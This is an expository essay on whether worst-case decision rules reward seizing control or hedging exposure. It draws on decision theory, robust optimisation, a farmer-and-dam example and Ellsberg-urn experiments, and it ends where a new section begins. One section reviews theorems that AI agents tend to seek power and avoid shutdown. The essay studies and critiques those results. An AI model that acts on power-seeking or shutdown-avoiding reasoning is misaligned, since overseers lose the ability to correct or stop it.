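# Does planning against a worst-case opponent reward control of the environment or avoidance of exposure?

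## Worst-case decision rules and their imaginary opponent

In decision theory, a worst-case rule is a way to choose an action without reliable probabilities. The agent lists the models of the world that it will not rule out, calculates each action's average result under each model, and takes the action whose lowest average is highest. Economists call this the maxmin rule, while statisticians, who usually count losses instead of gains, call it minimax.

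People often explain the rule with a story in which the agent picks a plan, and an opponent who has seen the plan then picks the model that hurts the agent most. An agent that plans against such an opponent might have reason to take control of its surroundings and remove other parties' options, or it might mainly have reason to hedge, withdraw and leave things alone.

### Unknown odds

A gambler at a fair roulette wheel does not know where the ball will land but does know the odds. Economists call this risk. They call it ambiguity when the agent cannot settle on a single set of probabilities, as when two forecasting services disagree about the chance of a rainy season and a farmer has no good reason to trust either. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2024) add misspecification, where every model the agent considers may be wrong because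 each is a simplification. Their example is a policy maker who must choose a climate policy using existing climate models.

An expected-utility agent, meaning one that assigns one probability to each possibility and maximises its average payoff, puts weights on the models and averages over them. The worst-case rule is for an agent that declines to supply the weights. In symbols, it solves

$$\max_{a \in A}\ \min_{p \in P}\ E_p[u(a)]$$

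where $A$ is the set of actions, $P$ the set of models, $u(a)$ the payoff of action $a$, and $E_p$ the average under model $p$.

Suppose the farmer can plant wheat, which pays 100 in rain and nothing in drought, or sorghum, which pays 25 in rain and 75 in drought. One forecast puts the chance of rain at 80%, the other at 30%.

| | Average if rain is 80% likely | Average if rain is 30% likely | Lowest |
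|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| Sorghum | 35 | 60 | 35 |

An expected-utility farmer who gives the forecasts equal weight plants wheat, which averages 55, compared with 47.5 for sorghum. A worst-case farmer plants sorghum because its worst outcome is 35, while wheat's is 30.

Now suppose the farmer plants a third of the field with wheat and two thirds with sorghum. She earns 50 in rain and 50 in drought, so her lowest average rises from 35 to 50. Dividing the field doesn't affect the weather, but it reduces her exposure, the amount by which her payoff varies with things she does not choose. A hedge is an action that lowers exposure without changing what anyone else can do.

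### Wald's game and Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem

*Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) gave the rule a general theory. Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, considered an experimenter who knows only that the true probability distribution belongs to some class. He treated that class as a "datum" of the problem, fixed before any choices. He then matched the problem, item by item, with the mathematician John von Neumann's two-person zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Nature chooses the distribution and the experimenter chooses the procedure. Wald acknowledged that the analogy is imperfect because "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the experimenter's losses. He called the pessimistic attitude only "perhaps not unreasonable" for someone who does not know what Nature has chosen.

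He also showed that, under weak conditions, an expected-utility agent could make the same choice as a worst-case planner, given the least favourable weights on the models. For the farmer, those weights are 40% on the wet forecast and 60% on the dry one. Both crops then average 50, as does any division of the field, and any other weights would let her expect more than 50 from one of the crops. An observer who saw her plant a third of the field with wheat could not tell whether she was planning for the worst case or simply held those beliefs.

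In Wald's game, each player chooses without knowing the other's choice, while in the popular story the opponent moves second. If the farmer can divide her field, the order makes no difference, and she can guarantee herself 50 either way. If she must plant a single crop in full view, an opponent who moves second can hold her to 35. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) makes a similar point about learning: an adversary who picks the distribution after the agent has received some evidence has more power than one who must pick it before, and this changes the agent's best rule.

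Critics often call worst-case rules far too pessimistic. According to *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014), a minimax agent is not rational, because it assumes that Nature reacts to each action, regardless of the evidence about which possibilities are plausible. This criticism seems right for an agent that admits every conceivable model, but it is weaker for the farmer, who has already used her evidence to narrow the list to two forecasts.

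In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986, usually cited in its 1989 journal version), Gilboa and Schmeidler started from an agent's preferences between actions, rather than from an opponent, and asked which preferences amount to the worst-case rule. Their motivating example was Daniel Ellsberg's bet on an urn with an unknown mix of colours.

Most of Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions are ordinary: the agent can rank any two actions, its rankings are transitive and continuous, and it never prefers an action to one that does at least as well in every state of the world. The interesting conditions concern mixtures. Standard theory includes an independence axiom, by which an agent that prefers one action to another must keep that preference when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third action. The worst-case farmer violates this axiom. She prefers sorghum to wheat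 because its lowest average is 35 and wheat's is 30. But if each is mixed half and half with sorghum, the wheat field becomes a field of both crops, with a lowest average of 45, while the sorghum field stays at 35. She now prefers the field of both crops, because the sorghum hedges the wheat. Gilboa and Schmeidler object to the independence axiom because it ignores hedging. They require only that mixing with a sure payoff, which cannot hedge anything, never flips a preference. They add a condition called uncertainty aversion, by which an agent that is indifferent between two actions likes any mixture of them at least as well as either.

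The theorem is that an agent's preferences meet these conditions exactly when there is a utility function $u$ and a closed, convex set of probability measures such that the agent ranks actions by their lowest expected utility over the set. If the agent prefers some action to another, the set is unique.

The theorem therefore derives the set of models from the agent's preferences, whereas Wald took the set as given. A wide set may reflect thin evidence or a strong dislike of unknown odds, and the theorem does not separate the two. This matters for any claim about what worst-case agents do, since their behavior depends heavily on which models are in the set.

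### A reference model and a penalty

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent took from control engineering a practical way to build the set. In robust control, the agent starts with one reference model and looks for a policy that performs acceptably across all the models near it. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, describe this as surrounding the reference model with a cloud of others that are hard to distinguish from it with limited data, and then adding a "malevolent second agent" who chooses among them. In its simplest form the problem is

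$$\max_{a}\ \min_{p}\ \big\{\, E_p[u(a)] + \theta\, R(p\,\|\,q) \,\big\}, \qquad R(p\,\|\,q) = E_p\!\left[\log \frac{p}{q}\right]$$

Here $q$ is the reference model and $p$ is the distorted model the opponent substitutes for it. $R$ is relative entropy, an average log likelihood ratio. It is zero when $p$ equals $q$ and grows as data drawn from $p$ become easier to tell from data drawn from $q$. The opponent tries to minimize the whole expression, but each unit of distortion adds $\theta$ to it.

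A large $\theta$ penalizes distortion heavily, so the opponent stays close to the reference model and the agent behaves almost like an expected-utility agent that trusts it. As $\theta$ approaches zero, the penalty vanishes and the agent considers only the worst outcome that the reference model allows. For a given action, the opponent's best reply is to multiply the probability of each outcome by $e^{-u/\theta}$ and rescale, which shifts probability towards outcomes with lower utility. If the farmer's reference model gives rain a 60% probability, her options score as follows.

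| Penalty $\theta$ | Wheat | Sorghum | One third wheat, two thirds sorghum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 60 | 45 | 50 |
| 200 | 53.9 | 43.5 | 50 |
| 50 | 36.6 | 39.6 | 50 |
| Near zero | 0 | 25 | 50 |

At a penalty of 50, the opponent cuts the chance of rain from 60% to about 17% if she plants wheat, and raises it to about 80% if she plants sorghum. If she divides the field, it leaves the reference model unchanged, because any distortion would incur a penalty without harming her. However, a farmer who trusts her model gives up 10 by dividing the field.

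When $\theta$ is large, the score of an action is roughly its average under $q$ minus its variance divided by $2\theta$, which is how an ordinary cautious agent might score it. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) instead interprets the parameter as the degree of rationality of an adversarial environment, with the full worst case as the limit where the adversary is perfectly rational. Hansen and colleagues show that the adversary is not needed, because an agent that is more risk-averse, or whose beliefs are slanted in a particular way, makes the same choices over time as one that imagines a malevolent player.

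They also give a version in which the opponent faces no penalty but must keep its relative entropy below a fixed bound. This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule with a particular set of models, and $\theta$ becomes the Lagrange multiplier on the bound. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, combine both rules in one formula by replacing the entropy term with a general penalty $c(p)$. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues let the agent start from a list of reference models and penalize the opponent for its distance from the nearest one. If that penalty becomes infinite, the rule reduces to the worst case over the list.

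### What the opponent is

In all of these formulas the opponent is the operator "min", which minimizes the agent's payoff. It has no body, no other goal, and no record of the agent's past actions. The closest thing it has to a resource is the entropy allowance, which the modeller sets. In the continuous-time version by Hansen and colleagues, the allowance carries over from one moment to the next as a variable they call continuation entropy. However, along the solution one can recover its value from the state of the world, so it isn't a separate stockpile that the agent could seize.

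Economists who use the device say much the same. QuantEcon's *Robustness*, a lecture on computing such policies, warns readers not to think the decision-maker is paranoid. It explains that the decision-maker uses the imaginary player to work out how badly a policy could do, and aims for a policy that does well enough across the set. Hansen and co-authors, in a 2006 passage quoted in Lanzani's *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, call the opponent's malevolence the agent's "tool for analyzing the fragility of alternative decision rules".

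The agent's actions can still affect what happens. *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2023) distinguishes decisions that change only the agent's exposure to outcomes from decisions that change how likely the outcomes are. An investor who picks a portfolio changes her exposure to asset returns but not the returns themselves, while a controller who steers a system changes the distribution of its next state. The worst-case rule covers both, because a model can specify what would follow from each action. In the basic theory, the set of models is the same whichever action the agent takes. The controller can choose actions that work well under every model in the set, but its actions cannot remove a model from the set. Later evidence may remove one, or may reduce the agent's concern about the worst case. In Lanzani's extension, that concern fades when the agent's models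 fit what it has observed, because the agent has become more confident and not because the opponent has become weaker.

### Two views of what the agent gains by

On one view, the agent has strong reason to take control by narrowing what the environment or another party can do to it. A worst-case rule takes the minimum over everything that could happen to the agent under any model it takes seriously, so the agent does better when less can happen. Suppose an upstream neighbour could cut off a farmer's water, causing the farmer a loss of 100. An expected-utility farmer who thinks this 1% likely would pay at most 1 to make it impossible. A worst-case farmer would pay up to 100 if her set includes a model in which the neighbour is certain to do it, and no other model would set a lower floor once the cutoff was impossible.

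Years of good behaviour by the neighbour lower that price only if they remove the hostile model from the set. She also cannot always hedge, because every crop she could grow may need the water. Odds are hardest to give for people who are free to choose what they do, so hostile models will tend to be models of other people. States reason this way in a security dilemma, where one state's steps to protect itself make another less safe, so both arm. The economist Kenneth Kasa similarly describes robust agents as imagining an "evil agent" who tries to subvert their control. The argument assumes less than the better-known theorems on power-seeking, because it needs only one goal and a bad enough model, while those theorems rely on resources and influence being useful for many different goals.

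On the opposing view, the agent gains by making its payoff depend less on what the opponent does. The opponent is a mathematical minimum, so the agent cannot disarm it, deter it or cut off its supplies. The farmer with the divided field was fully protected from the weather without acting against anyone, and a preference for such mixtures is one of the conditions that define the rule.

The agent must also apply its pessimism to its own attempts to gain control. If the farmer tries to seize the neighbour's dam, the attempt might fail, or start a feud that does more harm than the water is worth. An expected-utility farmer could still judge the gamble a good one, but a worst-case farmer has to evaluate it under the model in which the feud happens. Models disagree most about large, unfamiliar interventions, whereas selling the farm for a fixed sum is worth the same under all of them. If this view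 is right, worst-case agents should mostly diversify, insure, and stay with what they already understand.

Both sides can accept every formula above. A dam that guarantees the farmer 50 and a divided field that guarantees her 50 get the same score, because her payoff function doesn't count the water her neighbour loses. The two sides disagree about which option will usually be available to her, what she must give up for it, and whether her models include what the neighbour does next.

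## A small problem in which the agent can hedge or take control

Control that costs nothing can never make a worst-case agent worse off, which is why its price matters so much. Let $V$ be the highest worst-case score among the agent's actions. Two facts follow, provided that nothing else in the problem changes:

- An extra action never lowers $V$, because adding a score to a list cannot lower the highest score on it.
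- Removing models never lowers $V$, because each action's lowest average over the remaining models is at least as high as its lowest average over all of them.

A free extra action also never hurts an expected-utility agent. But removing a model may hurt it, because its average falls if the model was one of the better ones. Removing models never hurts a worst-case agent, and helps only if they include the worst model for some action the agent could take.

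Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, quotes the philosopher Dmitri Gallow on a similar claim about power. Gallow considers such claims uninteresting because "cost-free abilities are never instrumentally disvaluable" simply by the meaning of "cost-free". That seems right. The two facts show only that a worst-case agent would accept cost-free control. They apply equally to a cost-free hedge, and they don't show what the agent would give up to get either.

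### Actions that shrink the set

In the basic theory of the worst-case rule, the agent's actions cannot remove a model from the set. One branch of robust optimisation drops this restriction. Robust optimisation is the engineer's and planner's version of the worst-case rule: a plan has to work for every value that the unknown quantities could take within some "uncertainty set". If the set is decision-dependent, the plan itself changes which values are possible. The problem becomes

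$$\max_{a\in A}\ \min_{p\in P(a)}\ E_p[u(a)]$$

where the only new element is that $P$ now depends on $a$. Lefebvre, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Study for Solving Decision-Dependent Robust Problems as Bilevel Optimization Problems*, solve such problems as games between a leader and a follower. The leader commits to a plan, and the follower then picks the worst values that this plan has left open.

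Lefebvre and colleagues describe two common kinds of uncertainty set, and the worst-case rule favours intervention with one and restraint with the other. In a budgeted set, the planner can pay to narrow the range of each unknown quantity. They call this hedging, but by the definitions used here it is control, because it limits what can happen to the planner. In a knapsack set, total uncertainty grows with the number of things the planner does, so a planner who does less faces a milder worst case.

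Nohadani and Sharma (2016), in *Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, give an example in which a planner must choose a route from A to B through a small road network. A disaster could lengthen any road by up to half, but the total damage is limited (a budgeted set), so the disaster can hit one road with full force or several roads with less. The planner may strengthen one road, after which the disaster can lengthen it by at most a tenth.

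| Plan | Length without a disaster | Length in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Take the shortest route | 95 | 127 |
| Take a route made of shorter roads | 97.4 | 110.15 |
| Strengthen one long road and use it | 95.3 | 108.1 |

Hedging by changing the route shortens the worst-case journey by 16.85 units, while taking control by strengthening a road shortens it by only another 2.05. Strengthening also keeps the journey almost as short as possible when there is no disaster, but a worst-case planner ignores that benefit. Strengthening carries no penalty here. If it carried one equivalent to more than 2.05 units of length, the planner would go back to the hedge.

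Nohadani and Sharma also ran experiments on thousands of random networks in which strengthening a road had a price. In networks with 30 junctions, strengthening lowered the average total cost as long as the price was no more than about 4 per road. Even at a price of 1, planners didn't strengthen every road on their chosen route.

Planning for control is also harder to compute. A robust linear problem is easy to solve when the set of possible values is fixed and bounded by linear constraints. Nohadani and Sharma proved that the problem becomes NP-complete once the planner's decisions can shift those constraints, so nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2018) extends this dependence on decisions from ranges of values to sets of probability distributions, which are closer to the sets of models in the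 worst-case rule.

This work shows that a worst-case planner will sometimes spend resources to shrink the uncertainty set. Nohadani and Sharma's examples include strengthening a road and running a medical test, which shrinks the set by giving the doctor information. Neither takes anything from anyone, so we need to add another party to the problem to see when the planner would act against someone.

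### The farmer and the dam

Return to the farmer whose upstream neighbour could cut off her water. She has three options.

She can stay put and rely on the river. She then earns 10 if the neighbour leaves the water alone and 2 if he interferes, so her average is $10-8q$, where $q$ is the chance that he interferes. She knows only that $q$ is between 0.1 and 0.6.

She can hedge by growing a crop that needs no river water, which pays 6 whatever the neighbour does.

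Or she can try to seize the dam. She gets 8.5 if it works and nothing if it fails, so her average is $8.5(1-s)$, where $s$ is the chance of failure.

| | Lowest average if $s$ is 0.2 | Lowest average if $s$ is between 0.05 and 0.35 | Average if $q$ is 0.35 and $s$ is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 5.2 | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Hedge | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Seize the dam | 6.8 | 5.525 | 6.8 |

If the farmer knows that an attempt to seize the dam has a 20% chance of failing, she makes the attempt under the worst-case rule. An expected-utility farmer who puts the chance of interference at 35%, the middle of the range, does not try to seize it. So far this supports the view that worst-case planning rewards control.

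Now suppose the worst-case farmer is as unsure about her own attempt to seize the dam as she is about her neighbour. If the attempt's chance of failure could be anything from 5% to 35%, seizing the dam is worth only 5.525 to her, so she hedges. The expected-utility farmer's figures don't change, because the middle of the range is still 20%. The worst-case farmer's choice depends only on the top of the range. She seizes the dam if the top is below about 29% and hedges if it is above.

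If the crop that needs no river water isn't available, she again chooses to seize the dam, because 5.525 is still more than the 5.2 she gets from staying put. So doubt about the attempt restrains her only if she has a hedge available. When she is unsure about the attempt, the hedge has to be worth more than 5.525 to stop her, compared with more than 6.8 when she knows the chance of failure is 20%.

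The hedge can also lower what she would pay for milder forms of control. Suppose she could pay to fit the sluice with a lock that keeps the chance of interference from going above 40%. Staying put would then be worth at least 6.8. If staying put were her only option, she would pay up to 1.6 for the lock. If she can also hedge, she would pay at most 0.8, because hedging already guarantees her 6. A lock that only raised the bottom of the range from 10% to 30% would be worth nothing to her in either case.

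These numbers are made up, and different numbers would change which option wins. But anyone who argues that worst-case planning leads to control has to explain why the agent would be sure about its own attempt to take control but unsure about the other party.

### What the imaginary opponent adds

In the version where both chances are uncertain, the same model is worst for every action. In that model, the neighbour interferes 60% of the time and an attempt to seize the dam fails 35% of the time. Staying put does worst when $q$ is highest, seizing the dam does worst when $s$ is highest, and the hedge yields 6 regardless. The worst-case farmer therefore makes the same choices as an expected-utility farmer who believes that $q$ is 0.6 and $s$ is 0.35. This remains true if we take away any of her options or let her choose between them by tossing a coin. The wheat and sorghum example was different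 because drought was bad for one crop and rain for the other, so she gained by dividing the field.

This counts against the claim that imagining a malevolent opponent itself creates a motive to take control. A pessimistic farmer who has never thought about an opponent would behave the same way. Moderate pessimism is enough, since with a 20% chance of failure, any expected-utility farmer who thinks interference is more than 40% likely will seize the dam. The worst-case farmer imagines the same opponent whether or not she knows the chance of failure, yet she seizes the dam in one case and hedges in the other because her set contains different models. Thinking about an opponent might lead someone to include more hostile models, but that would be a fact about how people build their sets, not about the rule.

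The equivalence fails if no single model is worst for everything. Suppose the farmer has only two models of her neighbour. A strong neighbour rarely interferes but is hard to dislodge ($q=0.1$, $s=0.35$), while a weak one often interferes but is easy to dislodge ($q=0.6$, $s=0.05$).

| | Strong neighbour | Weak neighbour | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 9.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Hedge | 6 | 6 | 6 |
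| Seize the dam | 5.525 | 8.075 | 5.525 |

The worst-case farmer hedges if she must pick a single action. An expected-utility farmer would never hedge, whatever weights she gave the two models. Staying put beats hedging when the neighbour is less than 80% likely to be weak, and seizing the dam beats hedging when he is more than about 19% likely to be weak, so at least one of them is always better.

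Here the rule leads the agent to hedge, a choice that pessimistic beliefs cannot explain. But the hedge scores best only because its payoff is the same under both models. A sure way of taking the dam, with a payoff of 6 under both models, would score just as well. The rule adds to pessimism a preference for payoffs that don't depend on which model is true, and either a hedge or reliable control can provide them.

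The farmer can do better than 6, however, if she can toss a weighted coin and the imaginary opponent must choose a model before seeing how it lands. If she seizes the dam with a probability of about 61% and otherwise stays put, she averages about 6.96 against either neighbour. As in Wald's result, an expected-utility farmer who thinks the neighbour is about 56% likely to be weak would be equally happy with this plan. So whether this farmer hedges or usually attacks depends on whether she may randomize, which has nothing to do with how malevolent the opponent is.

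### Theorems about power-seeking

The best-known formal results on power-seeking involve no opponent. Researchers developed them to study whether advanced AI agents would seek power whatever their goals turned out to be. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state $s$ as

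$$\text{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;E_R\big[\,V^*_R(s)-R(s)\,\big]$$

where $R$ is a reward function, $V^*_R(s)$ is the most reward the agent can collect starting from $s$, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which it discounts each later step. The average runs over many possible reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

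Power in this sense is the ability to do well at many different goals. For example, let each state's reward be a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. A state from which it can move to either of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers.

Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options tend to have more power, and that optimal agents tend to move towards them. They define "tend" by shuffling any given assignment of rewards to states in every possible way. If the options in one direction include a relabelled copy of the options in another, at least as many shuffles favour the first direction as favour the second. Designers often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.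 Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents also tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but acknowledge that they do not yet understand formally when seeking power would disempower others.

The agent doesn't have to be optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, use the example of Pac-Man, who can die by meeting a ghost or survive to reach a cherry or an apple. If we assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in all six possible orders, death is best in two and a fruit is best in four. An agent that minimizes its utility would also choose death in two orders and a fruit in four. Turner and Tadepalli prove similar results for agents that choose partly at random and for agents that settle for any option above a threshold.

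Tarsney defines power more generally, by the lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) an agent can choose from. If one position offers all the lotteries another does and more, an expected-utility agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose it. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what such agents will tend to choose. An agent that finds most outcomes good mainly wants the power to avoid the few bad ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes bad wants the power to bring about the few good ones. Tarsney concludes that the claim that power is useful for most goals has some truth, but may predict little unless an agent has a good chance of near-absolute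 power.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical. He argues that even if power would help an agent achieve its goals, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue power, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but most of them wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because they care about other things too.

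Thorstad also objects to counting shuffled reward functions. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and that it can never leave. By the same counting argument, most reward functions would now send the agent to Dreamland. If we accept this, the danger has an easy fix. If we reply that a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, we give up the counting argument. Thorstad adds that we learn little about what an agent will do with the values it has by shuffling them. For example, someone who helps an old lady across the street isn't lucky to have avoided robbing her, even if there were many more ways to harm her than to help.

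The argument about worst-case agents needs only one goal, so the objection to shuffling doesn't affect it. The bank example does affect it, because the farmer's payoffs leave out her neighbour's losses. If she cared enough about those losses, seizing the dam would score below the hedge even when she knew her chance of success.

None of these four papers proves a theorem about a worst-case agent, which picks the action whose minimum expected utility over a set of models is highest. Turner and Tadepalli's agent that minimizes its utility is different, because it picks the worst action. Their most general theorem covers any decision rule that can be retargeted, meaning that for each assignment of utilities that leads the rule to one set of outcomes, there are reshuffled assignments that lead it to another set. They show that rules that depend only on the expected utility of each option can be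 retargeted towards larger sets of options. But they do not consider a worst-case agent, for which each option has a different expected utility under each model. Their counting argument seems to carry over when relabelling the outcomes turns everything that might follow from one option into everything that might follow from another. This requires the agent to be equally unsure about both options, so it wouldn't apply to the farmer, who knows exactly what her hedge pays but not whether she can take the dam.

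Tarsney shows that an expected-utility agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome for a large enough gain in power. A worst-case agent would make the same trade if it knew the exact risk. If it knew only a range, it would judge the trade by the highest risk in that range, as the farmer does with the dam.

The definitions of power in these papers also don't distinguish control from hedging. A farmer who can either use the river or plant a crop that doesn't need it has more lotteries available than a farmer who can only use the river. She therefore has more power by Tarsney's definition, although her neighbour has lost nothing. Tarsney makes a similar point with friends ordering pizza. Each would go along with anyone else's choice of toppings, so each has absolute power over the order without reducing the others' power.

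## Whether people facing unknown odds act as if someone had set them against them

The worst-case farmer makes the same choices whether or not she imagines an opponent, but real people may not. If unknown odds make them suspect an opponent, they might want to do something about that person as well as avoid the gamble. Most of the evidence comes from bets on an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961.

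### Ellsberg's three-colour urn

The urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. A person chooses between betting that a ball drawn from the urn is red and betting that it is black. She then chooses between betting on "red or yellow" and betting on "black or yellow". Ellsberg expected many people to pick red and then "black or yellow", and in later experiments many did.

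No single set of probabilities fits both choices. If she picks red because she thinks it is more likely than black, she should also think "red or yellow" is more likely than "black or yellow", because yellow adds the same probability to each. But she turns down the bet on "red or yellow".

Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case rule fits both choices. Suppose she thinks that anywhere from 15 to 45 of the balls are black. Red has a one in three chance of winning, while black's chance could be as low as one in six. "Black or yellow" has a two in three chance, while "red or yellow" could have a chance as low as one in two. However, the worst mix for the bet on black has 15 black balls, and the worst mix for "red or yellow" has 45. A real person who fills the urn once therefore can't make both bets as bad as possible, because that would mean refilling it between them.

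Ellsberg asked his readers to imagine that whoever offered the bets knew no more about the urn than they did. But in most laboratories, the experimenter both fills the urn and pays the winnings, so subjects have some reason to suspect that it was filled to their disadvantage.

### A friendly filler and a hostile one

Dominiak and Duersch (2015), in *Benevolent and Malevolent Ellsberg Games*, varied who filled the bag of balls that subjects bet on and what that person stood to gain. Their experiment in Heidelberg had 169 subjects, of whom 104 placed bets. In two of the three treatments, each bettor had an anonymous partner who added 20 balls, in any mix of black and yellow, to a bag of 10 red ones. The bettor then made Ellsberg's two choices, with a separate draw for each, and earned 4 euros for every winning bet.

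| Treatment | Who filled the urn | Filler's pay | Bettors | Share betting on known odds both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | Another subject | Whatever the bettor won | 31 | 22.6% |
| Malevolent | Another subject | 12 euros minus whatever the bettor won | 33 | 48.5% |
| Standard | The experimenters | None, but they paid the winnings | 40 | 57.5% |

The benevolent treatment differed significantly from each of the others, which did not differ significantly from each other.

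A bettor who sticks to known odds wins one bet on average, whatever the mix. If she bets on black both times, she wins 4/3 bets on average when all 20 added balls are black and 2/3 when none are. A friendly filler therefore wants to add only balls of her colour, and a hostile one wants to add none. Most bettors with a friendly filler bet on a single colour, and friendly fillers were more likely than hostile ones to add balls of only one colour. But the partners had no way to agree on which colour, so they gained almost nothing from trying to coordinate.

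Dominiak and Duersch argue that worst-case models cannot explain these results, because the bettors in every treatment had the same information about the urn. This seems hasty, since a filler's pay is evidence about what the filler will do, and a worst-case bettor could use it to narrow her set of models. But even if she narrowed the set to an all-black urn and an all-yellow urn, she would still do best by betting on known odds. She would bet on black only if she also had a hunch that her partner had chosen black.

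The standard treatment matters most because it resembles most earlier experiments. Its results were similar to those of the malevolent treatment, so Dominiak and Duersch infer that subjects saw the task as a game against the experimenter, who keeps whatever they fail to win. The evidence for this natural reading is fairly weak. With 33 and 40 bettors, the comparison could easily miss a real difference. Bettors in the standard treatment, who could only suspect an enemy, were also, if anything, more cautious than those who knew they had one. And a friendly filler gives bettors a new reason to back a colour, so the low figure of 22.6% may reflect attempts to coordinate rather than the absence of an enemy. A filler with no stake in the bet would have separated these explanations.

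Even against a real opponent, 45.5% of bettors bet on a single unknown colour, which no worst-case planner would do without some evidence about the mix. The published version, *Interactive Ellsberg tasks* (2019), draws the weaker conclusion that at least a quarter of subjects treat the situation as a game, while the others behave as models of ambiguity predict.

### Taking the opponent away

If people prefer known odds because they suspect the unknown ones are rigged, they should stop preferring them when nobody could have rigged the draw. Charness, Karni and Levin (2012) tested this in *Ambiguity Attitudes* by letting subjects choose which colour to bet on. They gave 272 students a series of envelopes, each with 36 slips of paper, and told them how many were red. The rest were green or blue. Someone who thinks green and blue are equally likely has no reason to bet on red when there are fewer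 than 12 red slips. Only 8.1% of the students started betting on red below that number and kept doing so as the number rose. In a follow-up with 132 students, the experimenters named the one colour that each student could bet on instead of red, and the share rose to about 24%.

Charness and colleagues suggest that the students feared the experimenter had rigged the odds against them. An experimenter who wants to save money can leave out the winning colour if he has named it himself, but not if the student has yet to pick it.

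However, a free choice of colour also gives the student a hedge. With 11 red slips, she can toss a coin between green and blue and win with probability 12.5/36 whatever the mix of those two colours, which beats the 11/36 she gets from red. A worst-case planner who trusted the experimenter completely would also toss the coin. So the rise from 8% to 24% could be due to suspicion, the loss of the hedge, or both.

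In *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity*, Oechssler and Roomets (2014) removed both the chance to hedge and the opponent. They asked students to hammer nails into a board without telling them why, then fitted the board into a machine in which rubber balls bounce off the nails into black or white bags. An urn would hold 30 marbles, nine of them green. The number of balls in each colour of bag would decide how many of the other 21 were blue and how many yellow. Nobody had tested the machine, so the experimenters knew no more than the students did. Each student made a single bet, on green or on one other colour that the experimenters assigned.

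Of the 121 students who saw the machine, 45.5% bet on green, although someone who thought blue and yellow equally likely would have expected 10.5 marbles of each. For a control group of 53, the experimenters had run the machine in private and said only that the mix was unknown. In that group, 37.7% bet on green. The difference is not significant, and its direction is the opposite of what we would expect if people avoided unknown odds because they suspected the experimenter. Asked why they chose green, 25 of the 55 students who had seen the machine said that it was safer, as did 15 of the 20 in the control group.

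Both figures are low for this literature. Oechssler and Roomets surveyed 40 earlier experiments and found that, on average, slightly more than half of subjects avoided ambiguity, with results ranging from 8% to 93%. Some of that spread may come from how experimenters make the urns. Li, Fairley and Fenneman surveyed 69 experiments, counted four methods, and warned that this variety makes results hard to compare.

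Chen (2024), in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, objects that the students with the machine had read that it was meant to make the urn unpredictable, which may have put them off. He thinks people avoid Ellsberg's urn for the same reason they avoid buying a used car from a stranger, because the other party knows more. This explanation doesn't require the other party to be hostile.

In Chen's experiment, the uncertainty came from other participants, who had nothing to gain from the result. Each participant sent the others one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley, and could bet either on a fair coin or on which symbol most of the others had sent. The 418 participants stated how much they valued each bet, and in 14 of the 16 sessions they favoured the symbols over the coin. Participants also favoured the symbols in a later version, where they chose one bet for a prize of 4 euros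 and the computer drew from a virtual urn of the others' symbols.

This looks like the missing treatment with a neutral filler, and it suggests that people don't mind unknown odds when nobody has an advantage over them. But Chen's subjects tended to bet on the symbol they themselves had sent. If they assumed that others would choose as they did, they thought their odds were better than even, and Chen accepts that this could have outweighed a mild dislike of ambiguity. They could also pick their symbol, which gave them the hedge that Oechssler and Roomets had removed. These two differences may explain why many people avoided the machine's urn but few avoided Chen's.

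*A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (2023) reports a result that does not fit easily with any account based on an opponent. A representative sample of 708 Americans could bet that two balls drawn from an urn would match in colour, with the first ball returned before the second draw. They chose between an urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls and one with an unknown mix. Equal numbers give a 50% chance of a match, and any other mix gives a higher one. With 60 red and 40 blue, for example, it is 52%. An opponent filling the unknown urn therefore could not lower the chance below 50%. About half of the subjects still preferred the known urn, and the experimenters' checks suggest that misunderstanding was not the main reason. These people seem to dislike not knowing the odds, even when the unknown odds cannot be worse than the known ones.

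### Paying for control

These bettors could only avoid the unknown odds. Betting on red hedged against those odds but gave no control over them. To test whether unknown odds also make people want control, an experimenter has to offer it at a price.

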